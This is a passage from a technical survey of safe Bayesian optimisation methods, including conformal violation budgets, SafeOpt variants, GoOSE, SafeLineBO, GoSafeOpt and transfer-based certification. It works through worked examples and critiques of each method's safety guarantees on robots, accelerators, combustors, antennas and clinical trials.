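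The guarantee assumes that, given the readings, the true function has the same distribution as the sampled functions. The method handles the unseen spike by assigning it a probability. If one sampled function in a thousand has such a spike, the estimated risk is one in a thousand, whatever the real system is like. According to the paper, the adjusted functions generally don't follow the Bayesian posterior, so even a correct prior doesn't ensure that this assumption holds.

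In a test on a real rotary pendulum, the algorithm tuned two gains in 20 trials without exceeding the limits on either angle, and the pendulum swung much less around the upright position afterwards. The theorem applies to each trial separately, with ν = 0.1, so it allows up to two unsafe trials in 20 on average.

### Learning from similar systems

Data from earlier systems of the same type are a less arbitrary source of such assumptions. In *Meta-Learning Priors for Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2022), Rothfuss, Koenig, Rupenyan and Krause propose learning the GP's prior from data on related tasks. Zhang, Park and Simeone object in *Bayesian Optimization with Formal Safety Guarantees via Online Conformal Prediction* (2023) that this approach has no formal safety guarantee.

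Data from other systems could provide a bound on a new system's norm that holds with a known probability. Suppose an engineer knows the exact norms of 19 drones and the next drone comes at random from the same production line. The engineer could use the largest of the 19 norms as the bound. The new drone's norm is equally likely to have any rank among the 20, so it exceeds this bound with a probability of at most 5%. The 5% is a rate across drones, and it no longer applies if the new drone has a different motor. In practice, the 19 norms would also be estimates. Later transfer methods, such as *Global Safe Sequential Learning via Efficient Knowledge Transfer* (2024), raise the same questions about whether the new system is similar to the earlier ones and how accurately the earlier ones are known.

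### Raising the multiplier after each violation

Zhang and colleagues make no assumption about the function but accept a limited share of unsafe trials. Their method adapts online conformal prediction, a technique that widens or narrows prediction intervals according to how often they have recently been wrong. In the simplest version, the experimenter observes, without noise, whether each trial broke the safety limit.

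Let eₜ be 1 if trial t was unsafe and 0 if it was safe. The algorithm keeps a score Δₜ and updates it after every trial:

Δₜ₊₁ = Δₜ + η(eₜ − a),

where η is a step size and a is a small internal target rate. A violation raises the score by η(1 − a), and a safe trial lowers it by ηa. The multiplier βₜ is the number of standard deviations that would contain a normally distributed value with probability Δₜ. A score of 0.8 gives a multiplier of 1.28, and a score of 0.95 gives 1.96. At a score of 1 or more the multiplier is infinite, so the algorithm can test only the seed.

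This limits the number of violations in T trials. Suppose the last one happens in round τ. The score was then below 1, since otherwise the algorithm would have tested the seed, which is safe. If V violations came before it, adding up the updates gives

Δ_τ = Δ₁ + η(V − a(τ − 1)) < 1,

so V < (1 − Δ₁)/η + a(τ − 1). Counting the last violation too, and using τ ≤ T, the total is less than

1 + (1 − Δ₁)/η + a(T − 1).

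Zhang and colleagues choose a so that this equals αT, where α is the share of unsafe trials the user will tolerate:

a = (αT − 1 − (1 − Δ₁)/η) / (T − 1).

They state the theorem for any α above zero, but the argument fails if a is negative. The run must therefore be long enough that αT is at least 1 + (1 − Δ₁)/η. As the run gets longer, a gets closer to α.

Take T = 50, α = 0.1, η = 0.2 and Δ₁ = 0.8, which gives a = 0.061. A run with an unreliable GP might start like this:

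| Round | Score Δ | Multiplier β | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.800 | 1.28 | safe |
| 2 | 0.788 | 1.25 | violation |
| 3 | 0.976 | 2.25 | safe |
| 4 | 0.963 | 2.09 | violation |
| 5 to 17 | 1.151, falling to 1.004 | infinite | seed only, safe |
| 18 | 0.992 | 2.65 | violation |

After the violation in round 18, the algorithm tests only the seed for another 15 rounds. If round 34 is also unsafe, the algorithm tests only the seed for the remaining 16 rounds. The run then ends with four violations in 50 rounds, or 8%, even though every trial away from the seed after round 3 was unsafe.

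The limit depends on having a safe setting to return to, not on the quality of the GP. A much cruder rule would achieve the same limit by testing anything until four trials have been unsafe, then staying at the seed. The conformal method should use its allowance better, because it becomes more cautious before the allowance runs out. But it counts a slight breach and a serious crash as one violation each, and on an aircraft the first crash may end the experiment.

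When readings are noisy, the algorithm counts a trial as unsafe unless its reading exceeds the threshold by some margin. If the noise is normal with standard deviation 0.1, the margin must be 0.26 for the guarantee to hold with 90% probability over 25 trials. To set the margin, the user needs to know how often large errors occur or estimate this from noise samples. The published proof assumes that a trial at the seed never counts as unsafe, but noise can make it do so. The argument from the last violation still holds, because a false alarm at the seed only makes the algorithm more cautious.

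Zhang and colleagues compared the conformal method with SafeOpt on artificial functions, averaging over 1,000 runs. With the right kernel and norm, SafeOpt had no violations in 20 trials and reached about 83% of the best value. The conformal method, with a 10% violation allowance, reached 84.5%. In a second test, they gave both methods a length scale three times too long. SafeOpt's violation rate exceeded 30% for much of the early part of a 50-trial run, while the conformal method stayed below its 30% allowance throughout. The conformal method also reached 97.5% of the best value by trial 20, while SafeOpt reached 94.5% by trial 25.

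### Judging safety against a treatment the patient did not receive

In a clinical trial, a new treatment is often acceptable if it does no worse than the standard one. Nobody can observe how a patient who receives the new treatment would have done on the standard one, so nobody can observe whether the trial was unsafe. *Safe Bayesian Optimization with Counterfactual Policies* (Avery, da Silva and Jensen, 2026) extends the conformal method to this case.

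The method requires Y(new) − Y(standard) ≥ −ω, where Y is the outcome and ω is a tolerance. It uses records of patients who received the standard treatment, setting some patients aside and training a predictor on the rest. For each patient set aside, it calculates how much the real outcome exceeded the prediction. Adding a high quantile of these errors to the prediction for a new patient gives an upper bound on what the standard treatment would have achieved. The bound fails with probability at most ε if the new patient is exchangeable with the earlier ones, meaning that their order carries no information.

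For ε = 0.01, the bound is finite only with at least 99 patients. With fewer, every new treatment counts as unsafe. With exactly 99, the quantile is the largest of their errors, and a new patient's error exceeds it in one case out of 100. Suppose the predictor expects the standard drug to lower blood pressure by 10 units, the largest error is 6 and the tolerance is 2. The new drug then has to lower it by at least 10 + 6 − 2 = 14 units to count as safe, although the standard drug probably achieves only about 10.

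Since the bound sometimes fails, some violations go unnoticed. Avery and colleagues allow for this by giving the conformal search a stricter target:

α′ = (α − ε) / (1 − ε).

For α = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, α′ is 0.04. If a constraint compares the new treatment with four standard ones, each with its own ε of 0.01, α′ falls to 0.01. When the new patients differ from the earlier ones, for instance because the second hospital serves older people, the method gives more weight to earlier patients who resemble the new ones, and the guarantee then depends on those weights being correct.

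The theorem states that each trial is safe with probability at least 1 − α, but its proof relies on the limit by Zhang and colleagues, which applies to the share of violations over a whole run. A run with four violations in 50 trials stays within a 10% limit, even if the second trial was certain to be unsafe. The proof therefore supports a limit on the average over the run, but not on the risk to the patient in any one trial.

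Avery and colleagues tested the method on a simulated chemical reaction, on film ratings and on random functions, with ten runs of each and α = 0.1. It flagged fewer violations than the limit allowed, and only a few of those were real. Unrestricted Bayesian optimisation far exceeded the limit. Noisy data or a poor predictor made the method fall back on the standard treatment more often but didn't break the guarantee. Using the wrong weights broke it, and so did ignoring a sudden change in the patients partway through. Avery and colleagues warn that controlling the violation rate alone is not enough for most high-risk uses, including medicine.

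### Three promises compared

Suppose a hospital tunes stimulators for 100 patients, with 50 trials each. The promises behind LoSBO, SafeOpt and the conformal method then allow very different outcomes:

| Promise | Method | Permitted violations | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certain safety | LoSBO | None | Safe seed, valid Lipschitz constant and noise limit |
| Safety throughout with 95% probability | SafeOpt | None for at least 95 patients on average, but no limit for the others | Safe seed, valid norm bound and Lipschitz constant, suitable noise |
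| At most 10% unsafe trials | Conformal method with the values above | Up to four for every patient | Safe seed, and violations that the experimenter can see |

The conformal method can't be tightened to match either of the others, because its formula requires αT to be at least 1 and so must always allow some violation. It is useful where one bad trial does little harm, as with a poor film recommendation, and where nobody can justify a norm or a Lipschitz constant.

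The estimated norms and sampled functions are attempts to keep SafeOpt's guarantee without its hardest assumption, but so far their guarantees are weaker. With ν = 0.1 for each trial, the function-based guarantee would permit an average of five unsafe trials per patient, about as many as the conformal method permits. The function-based guarantee also holds only if the patient's response is distributed like the sampled functions.

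## Searching without exploring the whole reachable set

Even when its certificates hold, SafeOpt can use many evaluations to expand the certified set in directions that may not help find the optimum, as with the poor setting 5 in the eleven-setting example. It also needs a finite grid, because it finds expanders by comparing certified settings with uncertified ones.

### What a grid costs

The table below shows how a grid with 50 points per axis grows as axes are added. The last column assumes that storing the two ends of each setting's interval takes 16 bytes.

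| Parameters | Settings | Storage |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2,500 | 40 kB |
| 3 | 125,000 | 2 MB |
| 4 | 6.25 million | 100 MB |
| 5 | 312.5 million | 5 GB |
| 6 | 15.6 billion | 250 GB |

Computation is a bigger problem than storage. If half of the six-parameter grid is certified, a direct search for expanders compares about 6 × 10¹⁹ pairs of settings. Fiedler and colleagues consider SafeOpt-type algorithms impractical above about three parameters. Adding parameters affects the confidence intervals much less, because the union bound depends only on the logarithm of the number of settings. For δ = 0.05, the multiplier in the first round rises from 4.8 with two parameters to 7.3 with six.

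A coarser grid doesn't really solve the problem, because the reachable set may shrink to the seed. Four points per axis give only 4,096 settings in six dimensions, but neighbours are a third of the range apart. A setting therefore needs a margin of at least ε + L/3 to certify any neighbour, compared with ε + L/49 on the fine grid.

Adding parameters also increases the share of the certified set that lies on its boundary. If the set is a block with 20 settings along each axis, its outer layer contains 19% of the settings in two dimensions and 47% in six. A method that measures the whole boundary therefore spends more of its experiments there as the number of parameters grows.

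### StageOpt: expand first, optimise afterwards

StageOpt separates expanding the safe set from optimising within it. In the first stage, it repeatedly tests the expander (as defined in SafeOpt) with the widest safety interval, until all expanders' intervals are narrower than ε. In the second stage, it runs an ordinary optimiser, such as GP-UCB, inside the certified set. Sui and colleagues point out that the first stage doesn't have to measure performance. In a clinical trial, for example, it could consist only of questions about the patient's comfort.

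Two theorems guarantee that StageOpt's first stage still covers the ε-reachable set and that its second stage finds a value within ζ of the best one there, where ζ is a second accuracy that the user chooses. But the bound on the first stage has the same form as SafeOpt's, so StageOpt explores just as much of the boundary. Any saving comes from the second stage, where GP-UCB concentrates on promising settings while SafeOpt's width rule also selects mediocre ones.

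The 2018 paper's experiments compared StageOpt with SafeOpt on random functions over a 25 by 25 grid, with one or three safety functions. They used 30 combinations of functions and 10 seeds for each. Over 100 rounds, StageOpt expanded the certified set at least as fast as SafeOpt and found good settings sooner. The safety functions had a tenth of the amplitude of the performance function. If SafeOpt compared unscaled interval widths, this difference in amplitude alone would have shifted its tests away from expansion.

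StageOpt's main drawback is that a user who has to stop during the first stage may have learned only which settings are safe, whereas a user who stops SafeOpt early has usually learned something about the best setting.

### GoOSE: expand only towards a target

*Safe Exploration for Interactive Machine Learning* introduces GoOSE (goal-oriented safe exploration), which can be added to any existing optimiser. The optimiser proposes a setting without considering safety, and GoOSE tries to certify it as safe. GoOSE expands the set of certified settings only when this could help to certify the proposed one.

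It maintains two sets, both by repeated expansion from the settings certified so far. The pessimistic set uses the lower ends of the intervals:

P(S) = {x : some z in S has ℓₜ(z) − L·d(z, x) ≥ h}.

These settings are certified, and GoOSE may test them. The optimistic set uses the upper ends:

O(S) = {x : some z in S has uₜ(z) − ε − L·d(z, x) ≥ h}.

The optimistic safe set contains every setting that the search might still certify as safe if the unknown values turned out as high as the data allow. SafeOpt applies its expansion step once per round, while GoOSE repeats each of its expansion operators until the set stops growing.

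A round then works like this:

1. The optimiser proposes a target from the optimistic set.
2. If the target is in the pessimistic set, the experimenter tests it.
3. Otherwise, GoOSE ranks the uncertified settings by how useful they are for reaching the target, for example by the length of the shortest path to it.
4. It takes the highest-ranked settings that a single measurement might certify. Among the certified settings that could do this, it measures the one with the widest interval, ignoring any interval already narrower than ε.
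5. It updates both sets and repeats steps 3 and 4 until the target is certified or drops out of the optimistic set. In the second case the optimiser has to propose another target.

How much this saves depends on how promising the uncertified settings look. In the eleven-setting example after round 6, settings 0 to 4 are certified. Suppose GP-UCB is the optimiser and ε = 0.5. The GP is very uncertain about setting 10, so the upper end there is 2.99, higher than the 2.93 at setting 2, and GP-UCB proposes setting 10. Reaching it requires certifying setting 5 first, so GoOSE measures settings 3 and 4 about ten more times each. By then the upper end at setting 4 has fallen below 1.5, which is too low to certify setting 5 even on the optimistic view. Settings 5 to 10 all drop out of the optimistic set at once, but GoOSE has saved little.

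Now suppose that the range ends at setting 5, where the upper end of the interval is 2.01. If the intervals hold, the upper end at setting 2 can't fall below the true value there, which is 2.5. GP-UCB therefore won't propose setting 5, and GoOSE takes no measurements to certify it. SafeOpt would keep measuring setting 4 until its interval was at most 0.5 wide, which takes about 15 readings.

With probability at least 1 − δ, GoOSE tests no unsafe setting, and its number of safety measurements has an upper limit of the same form as SafeOpt's, whatever ranking it uses in step 3. The optimiser makes the same choices as if it had known from the start a fixed safe set that contains R̄_ε(S₀) and lies inside R̄₀(S₀). If it would find the best setting in that set, it still does with GoOSE. The limit on safety measurements covers the worst case, where the optimiser's targets force GoOSE to explore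 the whole reachable set, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that GoOSE needs fewer measurements than SafeOpt.

The evidence for a saving is therefore experimental. On random functions of one and two parameters, with GP-UCB as the optimiser, GoOSE had lower average regret than SafeOpt and StageOpt. The advantage was larger with two parameters, but only ten two-parameter functions were tested. All the methods certified settings from the GP with a multiplier of 3, so the tests didn't use the Lipschitz rule that the theorem covers.

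The paper reports exact figures for a different task, in which a simulated rover looks for a safe route to a known goal. It compares GoOSE with SafeMDP, which explores without regard to the goal. On 800 artificial maps, SafeMDP needed about 2.5 times as many samples as GoOSE to find a first route. On real terrain data from 16 places on Mars, GoOSE needed 30% of SafeMDP's samples, 13% of its travel and 38% of its computing time per step. A third method, SEO, also takes the goal into account. It needed only 0.7% of SafeMDP's travel, but took five times as long to compute and isn't guaranteed to find a route even if one exists. These savings are large partly because a route to one point needs only a small part of the map, whereas an optimiser has to consider more of the possible settings because the best one isn't known in advance.

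### Swarms instead of grids

GoOSE needs fewer experiments but still relies on a grid. In 2017, Duivenvoorden, Berkenkamp and colleagues used particle swarms instead of a grid to tune a quadrotor. Each particle is a candidate setting that moves through the continuous range towards the best positions found so far. Moving a particle requires a GP prediction but no experiment, and the number of candidates no longer has to grow exponentially with the number of parameters.

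Searching with a swarm gives up the guarantee of finding the reachable optimum, since the swarm may miss a small group of expanders that a full grid would include. The method's safety is also heuristic, because it relies on GP intervals with a fixed multiplier. Stenger and colleagues list the quadrotor experiment under unknown constraints rather than safe exploration, and the unknown constraints category permits violations during the search.

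### SafeLineBO: one line at a time

SafeLineBO, by Kirschner and colleagues, runs SafeOpt on one-dimensional lines. It draws a line through the best setting found so far, uses SafeOpt to find the best safe setting on that line, and repeats the process from the new best setting. Fifty points on a line are enough whether the system has two parameters or forty. All the lines share one GP, so later searches use earlier readings.

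The direction of the line can be random, parallel to one of the axes, or an estimate of the direction of steepest improvement. With random directions and no safety constraints, the distance to the global optimum after K lines is on the order of K^(−2/(dₑ − 1)) plus the error of the line searches, where dₑ is the effective dimension, the number of independent directions in which the function changes. Halving the first term takes twice as many lines if dₑ = 3, about six times as many if dₑ = 6 and about 23 times as many if dₑ = 10. The method can be used without knowing dₑ in advance. Near a local optimum where the function is strongly convex (or strongly concave when maximising), convergence is much faster, and the work needed grows only polynomially with the number of parameters.

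SafeOpt keeps each line search safe under its usual assumptions, but a straight line from the current setting to the optimum may cross unsafe settings. Kirschner and colleagues therefore give conditions under which their line-search method can be expected to work, such as a convex safe set. They mention, but don't work through, a U-shaped safe region as a case that SafeOpt solves and their method doesn't.

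A simple version has two parameters, x and y, each between 0 and 5. A path runs from (0.5, 4.5) straight down to (0.5, 0.5), across to (4.5, 0.5) and up to (4.5, 4.5). The safety value is 0.5 minus the distance to the nearest point on this path, and the safety threshold is 0. The safe region is therefore a U-shaped band one unit wide, and L = 1 is a valid Lipschitz constant. Performance is y + 0.2x, which reaches at most 5.11 at the top of the left arm and 5.91 at the top of the right arm.

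SafeLineBO starts at (0.5, 4), where performance is 4.1. Any better setting in the right arm has y above 3.1, and the straight line to it crosses the unsafe space between the arms, which SafeOpt can't cross along the line. Lines that lead down towards the bottom of the U stay safe for longer, but performance at the bottom is at most 2, so the best setting on each line is still in the left arm. The next line therefore starts in the left arm, and the search never gets beyond 5.11, whatever directions it chooses.

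SafeOpt can follow the bend. On a grid with spacing 0.1 and ε = 0.1, each setting on the central path has a safety value of 0.5, so evaluating it certifies every setting within 0.4 as safe. In about 29 such steps, SafeOpt can move down the left arm, across, and up to the top of the right arm. Performance falls to 0.6 on the way, but SafeOpt continues because it can choose a setting as an expander even if its performance is low.

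SafeLineBO can't get round the U partly because it searches along straight lines, and partly because every line must pass through the best setting so far. Three straight lines would be enough if the second could start at the bottom of the left arm. Kirschner and colleagues expect the limitation to matter little in practice if there are no unsafe settings close to the optimum.

### Tests on a particle accelerator

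The main practical test took place at SwissFEL, a Swiss machine that accelerates electrons to produce short X-ray pulses. Operators regularly have to readjust magnet currents, beam positions and other parameters to increase the pulse energy. Experts selected groups of 5 to 40 parameters for the tests. A measurement takes less than a second, so an optimiser that needs much longer to choose the next setting would slow the work.

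The team deliberately detuned the machine, then ran the line method and Nelder–Mead, a standard optimiser for accelerators, twice each from the same starting point. The line method improved the pulse energy faster and ended at a higher value. In a separate comparison, the version with SafeOpt kept the pulse energy above its lower limit, and this restriction also seemed to speed up the search. After 600 steps, or about 15 minutes, the pulse energy was higher than with the previous expert setting.

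These results show that the method can handle many parameters on a real machine, but they are weak evidence about safety. Limited machine time allowed only a few runs, and the paper shows a single run with 40 parameters. The team had also wanted to limit electron losses, but the monitoring system wasn't available, so the only remaining constraint was a minimum pulse energy. Falling below that minimum matters to people using the beam, but it is much less serious than a crash.

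In simulations with two, six and ten parameters, each repeated 100 times, the line methods clearly outperformed the swarm method. With two parameters, they also clearly outperformed SafeOpt. The ten-parameter function was a single smooth peak, and points were safe where the function reached at least a set height. The safe region was therefore a ball, and searching along straight lines works well in convex regions like this.

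### LoS-GP-UCB: searching a union of balls

LoSBO, the method that certifies settings from a Lipschitz constant and a noise limit alone, also needs a grid in its original form. LoS-GP-UCB, its gridless variant, uses the fact that each reading y at a setting x certifies a ball around x with radius

r = (y − E − h) / L,

where E is the noise limit. With y = 2, E = 0.5, h = 0 and L = 1, the radius is 1.5. After 30 experiments from one seed, the certified set consists of at most 31 balls. The algorithm looks for the highest value of the GP-UCB score in each ball by gradient ascent from a few starting points, and then tests the best setting found. Two starting points per ball make 62 short searches, which a computer can run in parallel.

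LoS-GP-UCB tests only settings inside the balls, so the safety proof for LoSBO still applies. However, it is no longer guaranteed to find the reachable optimum, because it has no expanders and can stall as Safe-UCB can.

Fiedler and colleagues saw little sign of this in 1,000 runs on each of 100 random one-parameter functions. LoS-GP-UCB did only slightly worse than LoSBO, and better than SafeOpt with valid intervals. They suspect that the optimistic multiplier of 2 helped, as it did with LoSBO. They also tested LoS-GP-UCB on functions of two, six and ten parameters, but compared it only with random search, which shows little about how close it came to the reachable optimum. As in the LoSBO tests, they calculated the Lipschitz constant from the true functions.

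Even without a grid, the number of readings needed to cover the reachable set grows rapidly with the number of parameters. If each parameter runs from 0 to 1 and every reading certifies a ball with a radius of 0.2, one ball covers up to 13% of the parameter space with two parameters, 0.03% with six and 0.00003% with ten. Certifying half of the space therefore takes at least 1,500 readings with six parameters and 1.9 million with ten. With certificates of this size, these minimums hold however the experiments are chosen, so a search with many parameters has to leave most of the reachable set unexplored.

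### How many parameters people tune

In most applications, this problem hardly arises. In their September 2026 review of 110 hardware studies, Stenger and colleagues found that the vast majority tuned fewer than ten parameters, whereas research on high-dimensional Bayesian optimisation in simulation typically deals with more than 100. Engineers usually start from an established type of controller, which leaves only a few numbers to adjust. Sixteen of the studies used safe exploration. The study with the most parameters that the reviewers know of isn't one of these sixteen, but the review lists it among the local methods, which look for improvements close to a starting point.

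Recent work on larger problems also favours local search. BayeSQP, which Brunzema and Trimpe introduced in 2025, combines GPs with sequential quadratic programming, a classical method that repeatedly solves a simplified version of the problem near the current setting. It is a method for constrained optimisation, so it may break the limits during the search. A 2026 method by Stenger and colleagues chooses experiments for what they reveal about a nearby optimum. Small steps from a good starting point can help avoid unstable settings, but they don't guarantee safety without a certificate.

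Progress in ordinary high-dimensional optimisation may also be hard to transfer to safe methods. According to the review, one of the most successful recent changes is to favour long length scales, so that each reading gives information about a larger part of the range. This conflicts with the short length scales that safe methods usually adopt as a precaution, unless their certificates come from a Lipschitz constant instead of the GP.

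## Finding safe regions that are cut off from the start

A more efficient search still stays in the safe region where it began. In *BOATS*, Dharmaputra, Reckinger and colleagues (2024) used SafeOpt on laboratory versions of gas-turbine combustors. Flame and sound waves in these chambers can reinforce each other until the pulsations damage the material. One of the team's controllers picks up the sound with a microphone, delays and amplifies the signal, and plays it back through a loudspeaker. The algorithm tunes the delay and the amplification.

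Before the experiments, the team demonstrated a weakness of SafeOpt on an invented function of one parameter p between 0 and 16. Its safe settings form two regions, [0.5, 9] and [12.5, 15]. The aim is to minimise

O(p) = 100(3 sin(2(p + 1)^0.8) − 0.4p + 7).

The lowest value in the first region is about 101, near p = 7.5, and the lowest safe value overall is about −155, at p = 14. Starting from a seed in the first region, SafeOpt safely found the minimum there but never reached the second region. Dharmaputra and colleagues warn that this could also happen in an experiment. Their combustor pulsates at around 200 Hz, so adding 5 ms to the delay shifts the signal by one full cycle. Good delays may recur every 5 ms or so, with bad ones in between.

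More sampling would not have helped reach safe regions cut off from the start, because Lipschitz certificates can't extend across an unsafe gap, and the GP certificates that Dharmaputra and colleagues used cover only points close to the data.

Sukhija, Turchetta and colleagues (2022) state as a proposition in *GoSafeOpt* that if SafeOpt can't reach the optimum from its seed, it can't do so from any later certified set either. This holds for ε = 0 but is slightly too strong for ε > 0, because accurate readings can certify settings outside R̄_ε(S₀), and the search may get further from there.

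### A seed in each region

The simplest fix is to give SafeOpt a second seed. If the user also knew one safe setting near p = 14, SafeOpt could expand from both seeds and find the global minimum without any change to the algorithm or its proof.

To place a seed in a second safe region, the user must already know that the region exists and that a particular setting in it is safe. An older controller or a different operating mode may provide such a setting. A simulator may also suggest one, but if the simulator is wrong, the seed may be unsafe. Dharmaputra and colleagues obtained their initial safe set by measuring several settings beforehand. The safety guarantee doesn't cover such measurements because they come before any certificate.

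### Stopping a trial before it does harm

SafeOpt picks a setting and learns the result when the trial is over. On a robot, a computer can watch the trial and take over if it goes wrong. Baumann, Marco and colleagues (2021), in *GoSafe*, use this to try settings that have no certificate. In each round, their algorithm carries out the first of these stages that still has something to do:

1. It runs SafeOpt from the robot's normal starting state.
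2. It explores pairs of controller settings and starting states, to learn which controllers can recover from which states.
3. It tries an uncertified setting and watches the robot's state. If the state reaches the edge of the region from which recovery is certified, it switches to a backup controller.

If a trial in the third stage finishes without the backup taking over, its setting becomes a new seed and the algorithm returns to the first stage. If the backup does take over, the algorithm records the setting as stopped, and may try it again once it has learned to recover from more states. The second stage comes before the third because almost every trial would end early with few known recovery states. The second stage can also reach some cut-off regions without the third, because two settings may be cut off from each other when the robot starts from its normal state but connected by a route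 through other starting states.

The second stage needs a grid over states as well as controller settings. With ten values per coordinate, the grid for a robot with six state coordinates has a million states for every controller setting. Sukhija and colleagues consider more than three coordinates challenging for GoSafe.

GoSafeOpt gets its backup controllers from ordinary safe trials. If a controller runs safely from the starting state, it is also safe from every state it passes through, because what happens next depends only on the current state. Each safe trial therefore supplies a list of states with a backup controller for each.

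While an uncertified setting is running, GoSafeOpt looks for a recorded state x_s with backup a_s that satisfies

ℓ(a_s) ≥ Lₓ · (‖x − x_s‖ + Ξ)

for every constraint. Here x is the current state and ℓ(a_s) is the lower end of the confidence interval for the backup's safety value. Lₓ limits how fast safety changes with the state, and Ξ is the furthest the state can move between two measurements. If no recorded state passes, GoSafeOpt switches to the backup with the largest remaining margin.

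Suppose a tank starts with a water level of 1 m and must stay below 2 m. A known controller drains it to zero, so the recorded states run from 1 m down to 0, and the lower end of its safety margin is 0.8 m. Let Lₓ = 1 and Ξ = 0.1 m. An untested controller may then continue as long as the level is at most 1.7 m. If it keeps filling the tank, the computer detects that the level has passed 1.7 m before it exceeds 1.8 m, and the known controller drains the tank in time. If the untested controller instead lets the level fall to zero, GoSafeOpt certifies it as safe, however far its parameters are from any tested before, because only the system's behaviour has to stay close to earlier trials.

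The safety proof needs more than SafeOpt's does:

- The computer must measure the full state at short intervals, and the user must know Lₓ and Ξ.
- The system's future must depend only on its current state and the controller.
- Safety must depend on the worst moment of a trial, such as the smallest distance to a wall. With a limit on a total, such as accumulated heat, the stopped controller and its backup could each stay within the limit and still break it together.

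The switch must also happen before any harm occurs. A controller can change a motor command within milliseconds, but a doctor can't take back a drug that is already in a patient's blood.

### What the robots found

Baumann and colleagues tested GoSafe on a Furuta pendulum, a pole that a rotating arm has to keep upright. They tuned two gains, each between 0 and 1. The global search began after 20 trials in the first stage and 100 in the second. The backup controller cut most of the global search's trials short, but the search eventually found a second safe area with a slightly better controller than the best one in the first area. They ran the whole algorithm several times, and the pole never fell.

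The comparison method was expected improvement with constraints (EIC), which scores each setting by its expected improvement and how likely it is to be safe. EIC found a similar controller in 28 trials with 10 failures in one run, and in 18 trials with 7 failures in another. GoSafe avoided those failures but needed well over 100 more trials.

The proof doesn't cover this experiment, because the team fixed β at 3, measured the state 50 times per second although the theory assumes continuous monitoring, and searched for new areas only from the normal starting state. The data also don't show whether unsafe settings separate the two areas because, as Baumann and colleagues point out, a trial that the backup cut short might have ended safely.

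The best evidence of a search crossing from one safe region to another comes from simulation. Sukhija and colleagues tuned two controller parameters of a simulated robot arm with six state coordinates. A grid search, which would have been too dangerous on a real arm, showed that the safe settings form separate regions. Over 20 runs of 200 iterations each, SafeOpt stayed in its first region and hardly improved on its starting point. GoSafeOpt reached the other region and came within 0.007 of the best value on the grid. On average, 99.9% of its trials were safe, compared with 100% for SafeOpt. The failures happened during GoSafeOpt's ordinary SafeOpt steps, not in the trials with a backup ready. After crossing a gap, a search has to expand in a region where its model may fit less well.

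In a harder simulated task with four parameters, GoSafeOpt and EIC performed about equally well, but EIC averaged more than 15 unsafe trials per run and GoSafeOpt had none.

On the real arm, Sukhija and colleagues tuned three stiffness parameters for following a path beside a wall. In three runs of 50 trials, GoSafeOpt never broke the limit and found a clearly better controller than the particle-swarm version of SafeOpt. The researchers say they can't prove that this task has separate safe regions. The gain might instead come from the practical version of GoSafeOpt starting its global search before the local one has finished, which lets it jump ahead to settings that SafeOpt would have reached later by small steps.

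### Data from other systems

Readings from a simulator or a similar machine can certify that settings far from the seed are safe. Multi-task methods, including the safe version that Lübsen, Hespe and Eichler presented in 2024, model several related functions together, so a reading on one also gives information about the others.

Suppose that both systems have a prior mean of 0 and a prior variance of 1, and that their values at the same setting have correlation ρ. An exact reading of 2 on the other system gives a prediction of 2ρ for the new one, with standard deviation √(1 − ρ²). With a threshold of 0 and a multiplier of 2, the lower end of the interval is

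2ρ − 2√(1 − ρ²).

For ρ = 0.9 this is 0.93, so the rule certifies the setting although nobody has tried it or anything near it on the new system. For ρ = 0.5 it is −0.73, and the rule certifies nothing. The rule can certify settings across a gap because it doesn't need a safe path to them, but its reliability depends on the accuracy of ρ. If the user enters 0.9 and the true correlation is 0.5, the risk of a violation is about 1 in 50,000 under the model but about 12% in reality.

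Castell Blasco and Bouton (2026), in *Collaborative Safe Bayesian Optimization*, apply this idea to mobile phone antennas. Their algorithm, CoSBO, tunes either the tilt or the beam width of an antenna without letting too many users lose their signal. A new antenna has no tilt data, so CoSBO finds the existing antenna with the most similar response to beam width and adds ten of its tilt data points to the new antenna's GP. CoSBO then runs SafeOpt-MC with this GP. The method assumes that antennas that respond similarly to beam width also respond similarly to tilt.

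In one example run, which tuned beam width, CoSBO used the borrowed data to certify three separate regions and explored all three. It can therefore jump away from its seed. But separate certified regions may belong to a single safe region, and an ordinary search would eventually have joined them.

In the main results, CoSBO searched faster than SafeOpt-MC but did not find a better final setting. Castell Blasco and Bouton simulated 15 networks with ten starting points each. With the most similar antenna as the source, CoSBO reached the best tilt about seven trials before SafeOpt-MC, which could save a week if each trial takes a day. SafeOpt-MC reached the same value later, so that value was not cut off by a gap between safe regions. With the least similar antennas as sources, the two methods performed about equally well.

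The comparison tracked the best value found, which doesn't show how often borrowed data wrongly certified a setting as safe. The GP gives borrowed data less weight when the measured similarity is low, but perhaps not much less. The paper gives a squared exponential kernel with length scale 1. If this length scale also applies to the similarity score, the GP assigns a correlation of 0.61 between the new antenna and one with a score of 0. SafeOpt-MC's proof assumes that the readings come from the function being tuned, so it doesn't cover misleading data from another antenna. Castell Blasco and Bouton suggest requiring a minimum similarity in future work.

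### A control that always makes the system safer

Sometimes the user knows that turning one control down always reduces the danger. Losalka and Scarlett (2024), in *No-Regret Algorithms for Safe Bayesian Optimization with Monotonicity Constraints*, write each setting as a pair (s, x), where s runs from 0 to 1. The danger g(s, x) always rises with s and must stay at or below a limit h. In a drug trial, s could be the dose of one drug and x the doses of the others. If the upper end of the interval for g is below the limit at some s, every smaller s is also safe for the same x.

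This alone doesn't connect different values of x. Losalka and Scarlett also assume that s = 0 is safe for every x, which gives each x its own seed. Any safe setting can then be reached safely from any other by turning s down to 0, changing x and turning s up again. There may still be gaps between the safe values of x at a fixed s, but this route always avoids them. The algorithm doesn't have to follow the route, because it can start at s = 0 for any x.

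Their algorithm, M-SafeOpt, also avoids expanding where it cannot find a greater benefit. Suppose the toxicity limit is 1 and, for some x, the search has certified doses up to s = 0.4, where toxicity is at least 0.8. If toxicity rises by at least 0.5 per unit of s, no dose above 0.8 can be safe. If the benefit at 0.4 is at most 2 and rises by at most 1 per unit of s, the doses still to be certified can give a benefit of at most 2.4. Expanding here is therefore useless if another certified combination is sure to give 2.5. M-SafeOpt drops this x altogether if none of its certified doses could reach 2.5 either.

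The user must supply both growth rates as well as the usual norm bounds. The regret bound contains the factor 1 + L_f/L′_g, where L_f is the fastest possible rise in benefit and L′_g is the slowest possible rise in danger. If danger rises very slowly, the safe limit is hard to locate and the bound becomes weak.

Whether s = 0 is always safe depends on what x stands for. If x describes the patient and s is the dose, s = 0 means no treatment, which is usually a reasonable baseline. If x is the dose of a second drug, the assumption requires every dose of that drug in the search range to be safe when given alone, and the trial may be meant to find out whether that is true.

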